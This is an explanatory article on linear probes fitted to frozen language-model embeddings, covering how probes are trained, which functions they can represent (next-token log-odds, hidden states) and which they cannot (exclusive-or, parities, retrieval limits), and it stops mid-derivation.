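# Linear Probes on Language-Model Embeddings: What They Can Represent and Which Errors They Can Detect

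## What is a linear probe on a language model's embedding?

A linear probe is a small predictor that takes its input from inside a language model. The model turns a text x into a list of d numbers, the text's embedding h(x). The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, which gives w·h(x) + b. Training fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples without changing the language model's own weights. Engineers use probes to classify documents. Auditors can use them to look for systematic mistakes in another predictor, and researchers use them to argue about what a model has learned. All of these uses depend on which functions of a text can take the form w·h(x) + b, and therefore on how the model computes h(x).

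### From a sentence to a vector

A tokenizer cuts the sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here we assume ten tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model uses a table to look up a vector of d numbers for each token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how every layer then adds two updates to the vector at each position. The attention update is a weighted sum of transformed vectors from the same position and earlier ones, so the vector at "are" can gain information about "key" and "cabinets" but not "table". The feed-forward update works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to d numbers.

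After the last layer the model rescales each vector to a standard size, a step known as layer normalisation, and multiplies it by an output matrix W that has one row of d weights for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole final step in one line:

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W · LN(h_L))

Here h_L is the vector after the last layer L, LN is the normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. In what follows, the embedding is the normalised vector, which the output matrix multiplies. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary size of Meta's Llama 3 models as 128,256 tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter version, where d = 4,096, the output matrix therefore holds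 about 525 million weights. Each row of the matrix defines a linear function of the embedding, and the log-odds between any two next tokens are also linear in the embedding, up to a constant. A linear probe amounts to one more row, with a target that the user picks.

The sentence now has ten final vectors, but the probe needs one. With models of this kind, most people take the vector at the last token because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole text, as the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) explains. However, training shaped that vector to predict the next token rather than summarise the text, as *ReverseEOL* (2026) points out. In long texts, an early token's influence on the last position can also fade with depth. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports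 that last-token embeddings got sharply worse as inputs grew longer, while the average over all positions deteriorated less.

Because the probe is linear, its score for the average of the token vectors equals the average of its scores for the individual tokens. A signal present in only two of two hundred tokens therefore nearly disappears. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods on three tasks about environmental, social and governance content. The last token did best on the environmental task, and the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens did best on the other two. The best pooling rule therefore depends on the task, and the choice of rule is part of the definition of h.

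Some companies train models to produce text vectors. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to give related texts similar vectors. It appends an end-of-text marker to the input and uses the last layer's vector at that marker. Such a network still counts as frozen if nobody changes it while fitting the probe.

Typical values of d are in the thousands. They range from 2,048 to 7,168 in the 23 models that Kadav and colleagues list, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) gives values between 3,072 and 5,120 for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Width increases surprisingly little with model size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was by far the largest model with public weights when it came out, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, but its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a width of 7,168.

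| Model | Parameters | Layers | d | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 28 | 1,024 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | *From Associations to Activations* |
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 40 | 5,120 | *From Associations to Activations* |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | Hugging Face |

Between the top and bottom rows the parameter count grows more than four-thousandfold and d grows sevenfold.

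### The class of functions, and how training picks one

Once the model, the layer and the pooling rule are fixed, so is h. The function class, meaning the set of functions from which a training procedure may choose, is then

F = { x ↦ w·h(x) + b : w ∈ ℝᵈ, b ∈ ℝ }

Members of F differ only in d + 1 numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,097 numbers, compared with the network's 8 billion parameters. When the label is yes or no, people usually pass the sum s through the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) defines its probes this way and uses them to predict whether a multiple-choice option is correct. Because σ always increases with s, it preserves the order of the scores, so the embeddings of texts that score above any given threshold still lie on one side of a flat boundary in d-dimensional space.

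An audit "restricted to linear functions" is one in which the user can only reweight the d numbers in the embedding h. The probe can still be an extremely complicated function of the text, because h comes out of dozens of layers of attention and nonlinear transformations. The frozen network was trained for other purposes, and its nonlinear processing is fixed before the user supplies a label. Changing the numbers themselves would take fine-tuning, which is further training that alters the network's weights. Sometimes the restriction is deliberate. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), a study of hospital records, kept its probe linear so that any diagnostic signal it recovered would be attributable to the embedding and not to a powerful probe.

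Two standard procedures pick a member of F from n labelled texts. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·h(xᵢ) − b)² + λ‖w‖²

If H is the n × d matrix of embeddings, and both its columns and the labels y have had their averages subtracted, the ridge regression solution is w = (HᵀH + nλI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Refitting on the same data gives the same probe. Logistic regression suits yes-or-no labels. It treats σ(w·h(x) + b) as the probability of a yes and minimises the average of −log(probability given to the true label), usually with the same kind of penalty. There is no formula for the minimum, but an iterative search can find it because the problem has no local minima that aren't global.

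The penalty matters because probes often have more weights than examples. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), the probes had to recover the direction of an error measured in words and whether the required correction was 2 words or 10. The fitting set had 24 cases in four versions each, or 96 vectors, and for Llama 3.1 8B each vector has 4,096 numbers. Without a penalty, least squares can typically fit such a sample perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless on new text. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation. They fit the probes on five sixths of the cases, scored them on the remaining sixth, and repeated this for each sixth, keeping all versions of a case on the same side of the split.

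On 192 fresh vectors, the probe for the base version of Llama got the direction right 90.1% of the time and the size 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 88.0% and 85.4%. The input tokens, d and the fitting procedure were the same for both, so what a linear probe can recover depends on the particular embedding. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that claims about linear representation are well defined only relative to a model, a place in it, a feature and a dataset.

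### Approximation error and estimation error

A probe can do badly because F contains no good function, or because a poor function was chosen from F based on the sample. To see the difference, suppose each embedding has d = 2 coordinates. The first is 1 if the text mentions a medicine and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it mentions a dose and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, and the label y is 1 if the text mentions both and 0 otherwise.

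The linear function with the smallest average squared error is −0.25 + 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂:

| h(x) | True label | Best linear function | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Its average squared error is 0.0625. This is the approximation error, the error of the best function in the class, so more labelled texts would not reduce it.

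Now fit the probe by plain least squares to three texts, each at a different one of the four points. There are three numbers to choose and three labels to match, so the fit is perfect and the training error is zero. Yet the fitted function misses the fourth point by exactly 1, whichever three points the sample happened to contain. If (1, 1) is the missing one, for instance, all three labels are 0 and the fitted function is 0 everywhere. The average squared error over all four points is then 0.25. Of this, 0.0625 is approximation error and the other 0.1875 is estimation error, the extra cost of choosing the function on a finite sample. More data drives the second part towards zero. (If the labels were noisy there would be a third part, which no predictor could remove.)

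If the network supplied a third coordinate that is 1 exactly when the text mentions both things, the weights (0, 0, 1) would reproduce the label. The approximation error would then be zero, but the probe would have one more weight to estimate. The error also depends on how it is measured. Even without the third coordinate, the best linear function in the table classifies all four kinds of text correctly with a threshold of 0.5.

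Whenever the class of functions is restricted, the error has the same two parts, one from the restriction and one from fitting within the class. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections to a language model's confidence score that must keep the answers in the same order. In one of its examples, this requirement adds 1/24 to the squared error however much data there is, while the error from fitting within the class shrinks roughly like n^(−2/3) as the number of prompts n grows.

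### Predicting, gathering evidence, auditing

People fit a probe's d + 1 numbers for three purposes, and a result good enough for one purpose can be useless for another.

The simplest use of a probe is to predict a label. The hospital-records study averaged a frozen model's vectors over the tokens of each admission and trained a linear probe with seven outputs, one per category of diagnosis. Such a probe succeeds if it predicts well for new patients, regardless of why its predictions work. For a yes-or-no label, a common measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. A persistent risk is distribution shift, a difference between the texts used to fit or test the probe and the texts it is later applied to. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example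 with probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. A probe that worked on the dataset it was fitted on was in most cases close to chance on the others, and the weight vectors from different datasets were nearly perpendicular.

Other researchers want to learn about the model and use the label only as a tool for studying it. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, which includes the sentence about the key and the cabinets as an example, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models distinguish "ungrammatical" from "unlikely". They took 50,000 English sentences, made corrupted copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a logistic probe on the last token's vector, at whichever layer did best in development. On Swedish sentences, the English-trained probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the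 probability the model assigns to the sentence. They conclude that models learn, to some extent, to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

High accuracy alone is weak support for an argument of this sort. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), which studies image models, reports a simulation in which two hidden variables could be recovered almost perfectly by a linear probe on about a hundred outputs of an untrained network with random weights. Low accuracy also does not prove that a dependence is absent. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026), which applies ridge regression to protein models, notes that a low score is equally consistent with a real but nonlinear dependence.

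An audit uses the probe to look for errors in another predictor f, such as a hospital's risk score or a chatbot's stated confidence, which need not use the embedding. The probe's target is now the residual y − f(x), the true outcome minus the predictor's output. Dey and colleagues give an example of why this is useful. A system gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of the answers are correct, but the wrong 20% all come from confusing minutes with hours. The confidence is calibrated, meaning that among cases given a predicted probability p, a fraction p turn out positive. In a hundred answers, the residual is +0.2 eighty times and −0.8 twenty times, so it averages zero. Yet anyone who can recognise a question about converting minutes to hours can predict every failure.

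A linear audit tests whether the residual is correlated with any linear function of h(x). A predictor is multiaccurate for a class of functions if its residual is nearly uncorrelated with every function in the class. A probe fitted by unpenalised least squares is automatically multiaccurate for linear functions of h(x) on its own training data. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) restates this standard fact. Whether the audit detects the confusion of minutes with hours depends on the embedding. If some weighted sum of the d numbers tends to be higher for conversion questions than for others, the residual is correlated with that sum, and the audit will detect the fault given enough labelled answers. If every weighted sum has the same average in both groups, the correlation is zero and the system passes the audit.

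## Which functions of a text can a linear probe compute?

It normally takes an experiment to find out whether some weighted sum of the d numbers is higher for conversion questions than for other questions. For one family of functions, though, the answer follows from the model's last step.

### Log-odds between two next words

With u_a for token a's row of the output matrix, the softmax formula for a as the next token after text x is

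p(a | x) = exp(u_a·h(x)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(u_c·h(x)) over every token c in the vocabulary. Write the same expression for another token b and divide. Z(x) cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] = (u_a − u_b)·h(x)

A linear probe with weights u_a − u_b and constant 0 therefore computes these log-odds exactly for every text, and it requires no labeled data. The equation holds regardless of how well the model was trained.

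Suppose a film review is followed by the words "This movie is", and a probe compares "good" and "bad" as the next word. If d = 2, u_good = (1, 0.5) and u_bad = (−0.5, 1), the probe's weights are (1.5, −0.5). A review with embedding (2, 1) scores 2.5, which makes "good" about 12 times as likely as "bad". A review with embedding (−1, 1) scores −2, which makes "bad" about 7 times as likely as "good". Most of the probability may go to other words, such as "about" or "not", but that lowers the probabilities of "good" and "bad" by the same factor.

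Here the probe computes the model's preference between two words, so if the model misreads a sarcastic review, the probe will reproduce the wrong preference exactly. The words added to the review also matter, because without them the most likely next word is one that starts a sentence, such as "The", which has little to do with sentiment (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020, *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*).

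The log-probability of a single next token a is u_a·h(x) − log Z(x), which is not linear in the embedding h(x) because log Z(x) is not. But a weighted sum of log-probabilities is linear if its weights add up to zero, because the log Z(x) terms then cancel. The converse holds under the mild condition that the differences between rows of the output matrix span all d dimensions. Any weight vector w is then a combination of those differences, so every linear probe on the last-layer embedding is, apart from its constant, a weighted sum of next-token log-probabilities with weights that add up to zero. This describes the function class F exactly, but it isn't very helpful because the sum may involve thousands of tokens with no visible connection to the task. It is harder to say which tasks that people care about have this form.

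### Tasks that reduce to next-word probabilities

Saunshi and colleagues define natural classification tasks using p*(a | x), the true probability that word a follows text x in the training corpus. A task is (τ, B)-natural if some weights v_a, each at most B in absolute value, give the score Σ v_a p*(a | x) an average loss of at most τ. The loss can be the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), where the label y is +1 or −1. For sentiment, v_a would be positive for "good", negative for "boring" and zero for most words. B has to be large when the words that indicate the label are rare. If their combined probability is 0.1, a score of size 1 requires weights of about 10.

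Real models only approximate p*. Let ε be the amount by which a model's average cross-entropy, the quantity that language-model training minimises, exceeds the lowest possible value. Let γ be the largest number for which every text is at least γ times as common in the training corpus as in the task. Then some linear classifier on the model's predicted probabilities has a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

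The proof has three steps. First, an error in the score raises the loss by no more than the size of the error. Second, the average squared error on the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the average on the whole corpus. Third, by Pinsker's inequality, the squared error of the score on each text is at most 2B² times the model's excess cross-entropy on that text.

With B = 10, ε = 0.01 and a task whose texts are distributed just like the corpus (γ = 1), the square root in the bound is about 1.4. This guarantee is useless, because a classifier that always outputs 0 has a hinge loss of only 1. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would require an ε of 0.00005, or a thousandth of that if γ were 0.001. The bound covers the worst case, in which all of the model's errors may fall on film reviews, and Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version for errors that are spread more evenly. Still, the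 theorem is more useful for explaining why improving a language model should improve its probes than for predicting how accurate any probe will be.

This classifier also differs from a linear probe because it computes a weighted sum of probabilities, while the probe computes a linear function of h(x). With one positive and one negative word of equal and opposite weight, this difference doesn't change the classification, because p(good) exceeds p(bad) exactly when the log-odds are positive. With more words, the two kinds of score can give different classifications.

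Saunshi and colleagues get closer to h(x) by averaging the output rows, weighted by the predicted probabilities: m(x) = Σ p(a | x) u_a. This vector has d numbers, like the embedding. The same bound holds for linear classifiers on m(x), with ε now measured against the best model that has the same output rows, as long as each weight v_a is a linear function of u_a. Words with similar rows must then have similar weights, which seems reasonable for synonyms.

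The last step, from m(x) to h(x), needs the stronger assumption that log Z is a quadratic function of h. Since m is the gradient of log Z with respect to h, m would then be linear in h, and a probe on h could do anything that a probe on m can. The assumption would hold approximately if the output rows were scattered like draws from a Gaussian distribution. In GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, a quadratic fit log Z well, but the linear relation between h and m was weak. The best linear fit left 18% of the squared length of m unexplained on IMDb film reviews, 28% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 39% on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories.

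The experiments on the small version of GPT-2 are more encouraging than the bounds. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers, in per cent, with and without a prompt suited to the task:

| Input to the classifier | Sentiment | Sentiment + prompt | News topic | News topic + prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding h (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Averaged output rows m (768) | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
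| Probabilities of up to 30 chosen words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Random projection of all probabilities (768) | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |

A linear probe gets most of the accuracy from the probabilities of just 30 well-chosen words, so these tasks are close to sentence completion. A random mixture of all the probabilities does much worse, even with 768 numbers. But h beats m in every column. The theory doesn't explain why, and Saunshi and colleagues leave the question open.

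### Recovering a hidden state

Calling a task natural assumes that its answer can be recovered from next-word probabilities. *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2021) derives this by modeling text as the output of a hidden Markov model. In such a model, an unobserved state changes at random, and at each step it produces a token with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The label is 1 when a weighted sum of the probabilities of the possible initial states, given the text, is at least zero.

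Their language model fills in masked tokens from the words on both sides, and they assume that it does so with exactly the right probabilities. Put an empty slot in front of the text and ask the model to fill it. If E is the matrix whose columns hold each state's token probabilities, then

P(token in the slot | text) = E · P(state at the slot | text)

When the columns of E are linearly independent, another matrix undoes the multiplication by E. Applying it to the model's output gives the probabilities of the states, and some further linear algebra leads from there to the label. A linear classifier on the predicted probabilities therefore gets every label right. (The theorem also requires that every initial state is possible and that the chain does not get stuck in some of its states.)

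Suppose a writer is in one of two states, "pleased" or "displeased", and there are three words. A pleased writer produces "good", "bad" and "film" with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and a displeased one with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If q is the probability that the writer is pleased, the model predicts "good" with probability 0.1 + 0.4q. So q is a linear function of the predicted probability, and a prediction of 0.4 means q = 0.75.

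Suppose there is also a "torn" state with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, halfway between the other two. A text certain to be from a torn writer then leads to the same prediction as one equally likely to be from a pleased or a displeased writer, so no function of that prediction, linear or not, can separate the two cases. This failure is unavoidable whenever there are more states than tokens, because the columns of E cannot then be linearly independent. Wei and colleagues expect real text to have more states than tokens, since hidden Markov models of language improve as they get more states.

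They tested this on artificial text with a vocabulary of 10 tokens and between 4 and 30 hidden states. Linear classifiers did poorly once there were more states than tokens. Accuracy recovered substantially when they also trained a prompt, a sequence of 20 vectors placed before the text, while keeping the model's weights fixed. In theory, a good prompt can rule out the states irrelevant to the label, so only the remaining columns of E need to be independent. But a trained prompt changes the embedding, so the classifier is no longer a probe on a fixed h.

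Real language models depart from the theorem in other ways. Their probabilities are not exact, and no finite list of hidden states is known to generate English. The classifier also has one weight for every token in the vocabulary, far more than the d weights of a linear probe on the embedding. The theorem is best read as an explanation of how word prediction can reveal a hidden cause.

### Probing the text without the question

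People who fit probes often embed the text alone, without appending "This movie is". The log-odds equation then compares the probabilities of words that might follow the bare text, but doesn't directly compare "good" and "bad" as verdicts.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give a condition under which a probe on the bare text can still do the job. Let s be a text and q a question such as "Is the text written in English?", and write s+q for the text followed by the question. Suppose that, in the directions that separate "yes" from "no", the embedding of s+q is a matrix A times the embedding of s, plus a constant vector. Substituting this into the log-odds equation gives

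log [ p(yes | s+q) / p(no | s+q) ] = Aᵀ(u_yes − u_no)·h(s) + constant

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the text alone, and it returns the answer the model would have given if asked. Whether a suitable A exists for a given question depends on the model. The same A must work for every text, which is a strong requirement when the model has dozens of nonlinear layers.

Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have this property or none do. In the simplest case, two models have equal d, and in each model both the embeddings and the differences between output rows span all d dimensions. If the two models always predict the same probabilities, an invertible matrix M turns one model's embedding into the other's. The two models therefore have the same class of linear functions, as expected if every linear probe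 is a comparison of log-probabilities.

The spanning condition is needed because any part of the embedding that has no effect on the predictions can be changed arbitrarily. For example, suppose we add one coordinate to a model's embedding and give every token a weight of zero on it. The predictions stay the same whatever the coordinate contains. If it records whether the text has an odd number of words, a linear probe can read that off, which may not be possible with the original embedding. The all-or-none theorem covers models with such unused parts only when the property in question does not depend on them.

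Two embeddings with the same function class can still yield different probes. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) analyze the effect of replacing an embedding h with Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a shift. Replacing the weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw and adjusting the constant leaves every output of the probe unchanged. But the ridge penalty λ‖w‖² changes unless A only rotates or reflects. If one coordinate becomes ten times larger, its weight can shrink tenfold and its contribution to the penalty a hundredfold, so ridge regression will rely on that coordinate more. The best achievable error is the same for both embeddings, but the probes fitted to a small sample may differ.

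These results apply to models that predict exactly the same probabilities with the same vocabulary, which separately trained models never do. Marconato and colleagues also note that no model of this form can match the true distribution perfectly, because the softmax gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, while many sequences never occur in real text. They find that plots of language models' embeddings often show parallel lines, a regularity that identical predictions alone would not guarantee. They suspect that the choice of d, the architecture or the training algorithm is responsible.

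### Why one direction can serve many texts

A linear probe for gender would be of little use if it needed different weights to separate "king" from "queen" than to separate "man" from "woman". Several lines of work try to explain why one set of weights is often enough. A probe's success does not show which explanation is correct, partly because almost any target is linear in enough random features.

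*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes linear representations to training. In its framework, a text fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, and the next word settles all remaining concepts. Suppose the model has learned that, whenever gender is open, the odds of male against female do not depend on the other concepts. Jiang and colleagues show that the differences between output rows for word pairs that differ only in gender must then be parallel, at least within the span of the embeddings of texts that leave gender open. For those embeddings, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "man" against "woman", so one set of weights works for both pairs.

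The premise holds if the concepts are independent, but in real language they rarely are. For example, royalty and gender are not independent in most history books. A second theorem does not assume independence. Jiang and colleagues hold the embeddings fixed and use gradient descent to train only the output rows, on a simplified loss for telling "concept present" from "concept absent". The differences for all word pairs then turn towards the same direction. This setup covers only a small part of real training, in which embeddings and output rows change together.

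Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for the cause in the architecture. A transformer's output matrix is linear, so any feature the matrix uses must be available to a linear function. Their main theorem shows that if a fixed weighted sum w·h recovers a feature in every context, the embeddings of texts with the same value of that feature can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. This is correct but nearly restates the premise, and the theorem gives no way to tell which features of a text can be recovered like this.

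In one experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual output matrix. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. In runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circle, the linear probe also succeeded. So a network can hold and use an answer in a form that no linear probe can read. This can't happen for the predicted token when the network has an ordinary output matrix, because that matrix is already a linear probe for the token.

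Saurez and colleagues also used the vector for a class name, such as "France", to classify descriptions that leave the name out, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". This method needs no labelled examples. In Llama 3 8B, its accuracy was 83% on five countries and 84% on six kinds of animal, but 52% on six emotions. Those figures come from the best single attention head for each task, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on emotions was 17%, no better than guessing.

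A plain sum of vectors for "actor", "see" and "chef" is the same whether the actor saw the chef or the chef saw the actor. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) suggests a more detailed scheme, in which models bind each word (a filler) to its position in the structure (a role). The binding of filler f to role r is a table of the products of each coordinate of f's vector with each coordinate of r's. The model adds up the tables for subject, verb and object, and a linear map turns the sum into the embedding.

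If the role vectors are linearly independent, some vector has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the others. Multiplying the summed table by this vector leaves only the subject's filler. In the simplest case, each role has its own block of coordinates, and the probe uses only the subject's block. Undoing the linear map, extracting the filler and comparing it with the known words are all linear steps, so a single linear probe can do all three.

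Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. It explained over 90% of the variance in the vectors of three text-embedding models and over 60% in three language models, for which they used the vector at the full stop. Probes computed from the fitted formula largely matched the accuracy of probes trained as classifiers. However, fitting the formula used the known subject, verb and object of each sentence, and fixed templates differ greatly from ordinary prose.

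They also found cases where the linear formula approximates a network's vectors well, but linear probes cannot accurately recover some of the information in them. In some small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse lists of six numbers, neither kind of probe could accurately read certain positions. Yet when the researchers replaced the networks' vectors with the formula's approximations, the decoders gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average.

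### Where the guarantees stop

The log-odds equation holds only for the last layer, because it requires the output matrix to multiply h(x) directly. The results on m(x) by Saunshi and colleagues and the theorems of Marconato and colleagues are limited to the last layer too. Lee and colleagues stress that the same limit applies to the theorems of Jiang and colleagues, though other researchers sometimes cite those theorems in support of probes on middle layers. One layer earlier, an attention update and a feed-forward update still lie between the vector and the output, so the weights u_a − u_b need not mean anything there. The architectural argument also applies to earlier layers, because attention applies linear maps to their vectors, but it covers only the features that such a map recovers.

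Pooling also affects what a probe computes. If h is the average over all positions, the weights u_a − u_b give exactly the average log-odds of a against b as the next token across the text, but people seldom need this quantity. There is no such guarantee for a model such as Qwen3-Embedding, because people compare its vectors with one another and no output matrix turns them into word probabilities. The evidence that linear probes work on such vectors is purely experimental, as is the evidence for middle layers. According to Lee and colleagues, studies most often find the clearest linear structure in those layers, but nobody has yet explained why.

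## Which functions are out of its reach?

A linear probe only adds up a separate contribution from each coordinate, so it has trouble when the meaning of one coordinate depends on the value of another. This can happen with as few as two coordinates.

### The product of two features

Suppose an embedding of film reviews has two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a is +1 if the wording is favourable and −1 if hostile, and b is +1 if the reviewer is sincere and −1 if sarcastic. The four combinations are equally common. The label y is +1 if the reviewer liked the film and −1 otherwise. Sarcasm reverses the meaning of the wording, so y = ab, which is the exclusive-or function.

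| a | b | y = ab | Score of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | c + w₁ + w₂ |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | c − w₁ − w₂ |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | c + w₁ − w₂ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | c − w₁ + w₂ |

The scores of the liked films average c, and so do the scores of the disliked ones, so no choice of weights gives a score that correlates with the label. Least squares sets both weights to zero, and its squared error is 1, the same as the best prediction made without the embedding. The AUC is exactly 0.5 for any weights, because flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the label unchanged and reflects the score around c. A liked film therefore outranks a disliked one as often as the reverse.

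No threshold can get all four rows right either, because c would have to lie both above and below it. A threshold can get three rows right, for instance by predicting "liked" only when a and b are both +1. But logistic regression, like least squares, leaves the weights at zero here, so it does not produce that rule.

As in the example of the medicine and the dose, adding one coordinate, here ab, removes the error. A single feed-forward update can compute it, since ab = |a + b| − 1 for these values. Whether a linear probe can represent the reviewer's verdict therefore depends on whether the network has computed ab by the layer the probe reads. The limit depends on both the embedding and the target. If the coordinates were a and ab instead of a and b, they would carry the same information, but the verdict would be a linear function of them and sarcasm would not.

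Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues probed a small GPT model trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour is the product of two ±1 features, its ownership and the colour of the player to move. If an embedding holds these features as separate coordinates, a linear probe can read ownership but not colour, which is the exclusive or of the two. Two linear probes could still recover colour, one fitted to Black's turns and the other to White's.

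By the same arithmetic, if a predictor's residual is proportional to ab, its errors cancel within every group defined by a or b alone, so a linear audit on these two coordinates does not detect them.

### Every parity of 30 bits

Adding one coordinate that holds the target's value is enough to make any single target linearly readable. The number of dimensions becomes a limit when one embedding has to serve many targets. These targets can be written as a table with a row for each target and a column for each text, where every entry is +1 or −1. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) defines the table's sign rank as the smallest d for which some choice of d-dimensional embeddings v_j and weights u_i gives u_i·v_j the right sign in every cell. Because the definition allows any embeddings, a lower bound on the sign rank applies to every possible network.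 A constant term in the probe reduces the required dimension by at most one.

The table of parities has a high sign rank. Let each text be a string of m bits and each target a set of positions, with label +1 if the string has an even number of ones at those positions and −1 if it has an odd number. There are N = 2^m strings and equally many sets of positions. In 2002 Forster proved that the sign rank of this table is at least √N. For 30 bits, this bound is 2^15 = 32,768, more than four times the width of Kimi K3.

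The argument compares two estimates of the sum of A_ij u_i·v_j over the whole table. Here A_ij is the entry for target i and text j, and every u_i and v_j is a vector of length 1.

- Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the strings, so the rows of the table are perpendicular. It follows that the sum is at most N√N.
- Forster showed that one can transform any correct arrangement in d dimensions, without changing a sign, until the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions. The squares (u_i·v_j)² in each row then add up to N/d. No number between 0 and 1 is smaller than its square, so the absolute values in each row add up to at least N/d. If every sign is right, the whole sum is therefore at least N²/d.

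Together these give N²/d ≤ N√N, and so d ≥ √N.

This is only a lower bound. A construction in *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) implies that 3^15 (about 14 million) dimensions are enough for 30 bits. Using one coordinate per parity would take about a billion.

The bound also assumes that every probe is right on every string. Bindua and colleagues instead allow each probe a fixed error rate, and show that the requirement for parities then grows much more slowly than √N as the strings get longer. At 30 bits, however, their formula still gives more than 100 million with its unknown constants set to 1, so it doesn't lower the requirement at that length. For a table filled in at random, the requirement stays nearly proportional to N even with errors allowed.

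Few people need every parity of a text, but more ordinary combinations of conditions can also require many dimensions. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) gives a family of conditions that a linear function can test in d + 1 dimensions, and shows that joining them in pairs with "and" raises the sign rank exponentially. The texts that meet two linear conditions fill a wedge, which a single flat boundary can't separate from the rest of the space. A user can fit two probes and combine their answers, but the combination is no longer a linear probe.

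### Search engines and the LIMIT dataset

Document search tests this theory in practice. A typical system computes an embedding h(x) for every document in advance, turns each query into a vector u, and returns the k documents with the highest u·h(x). Each query vector acts as the weights of a linear probe whose target is "relevant to this query".

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions it takes to make every set of k documents out of n retrievable. They require vectors of length 1 and a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest relevant score and the highest irrelevant one. Then

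d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The gap forces the query vectors for different sets to be at least 2γ apart, and only (1 + 1/γ)^d vectors can keep that distance. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for k = 2, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000.

Without a required gap, the number of documents stops mattering. Give each document a different number t and the embedding (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve the documents numbered t₁ and t₂, use the score

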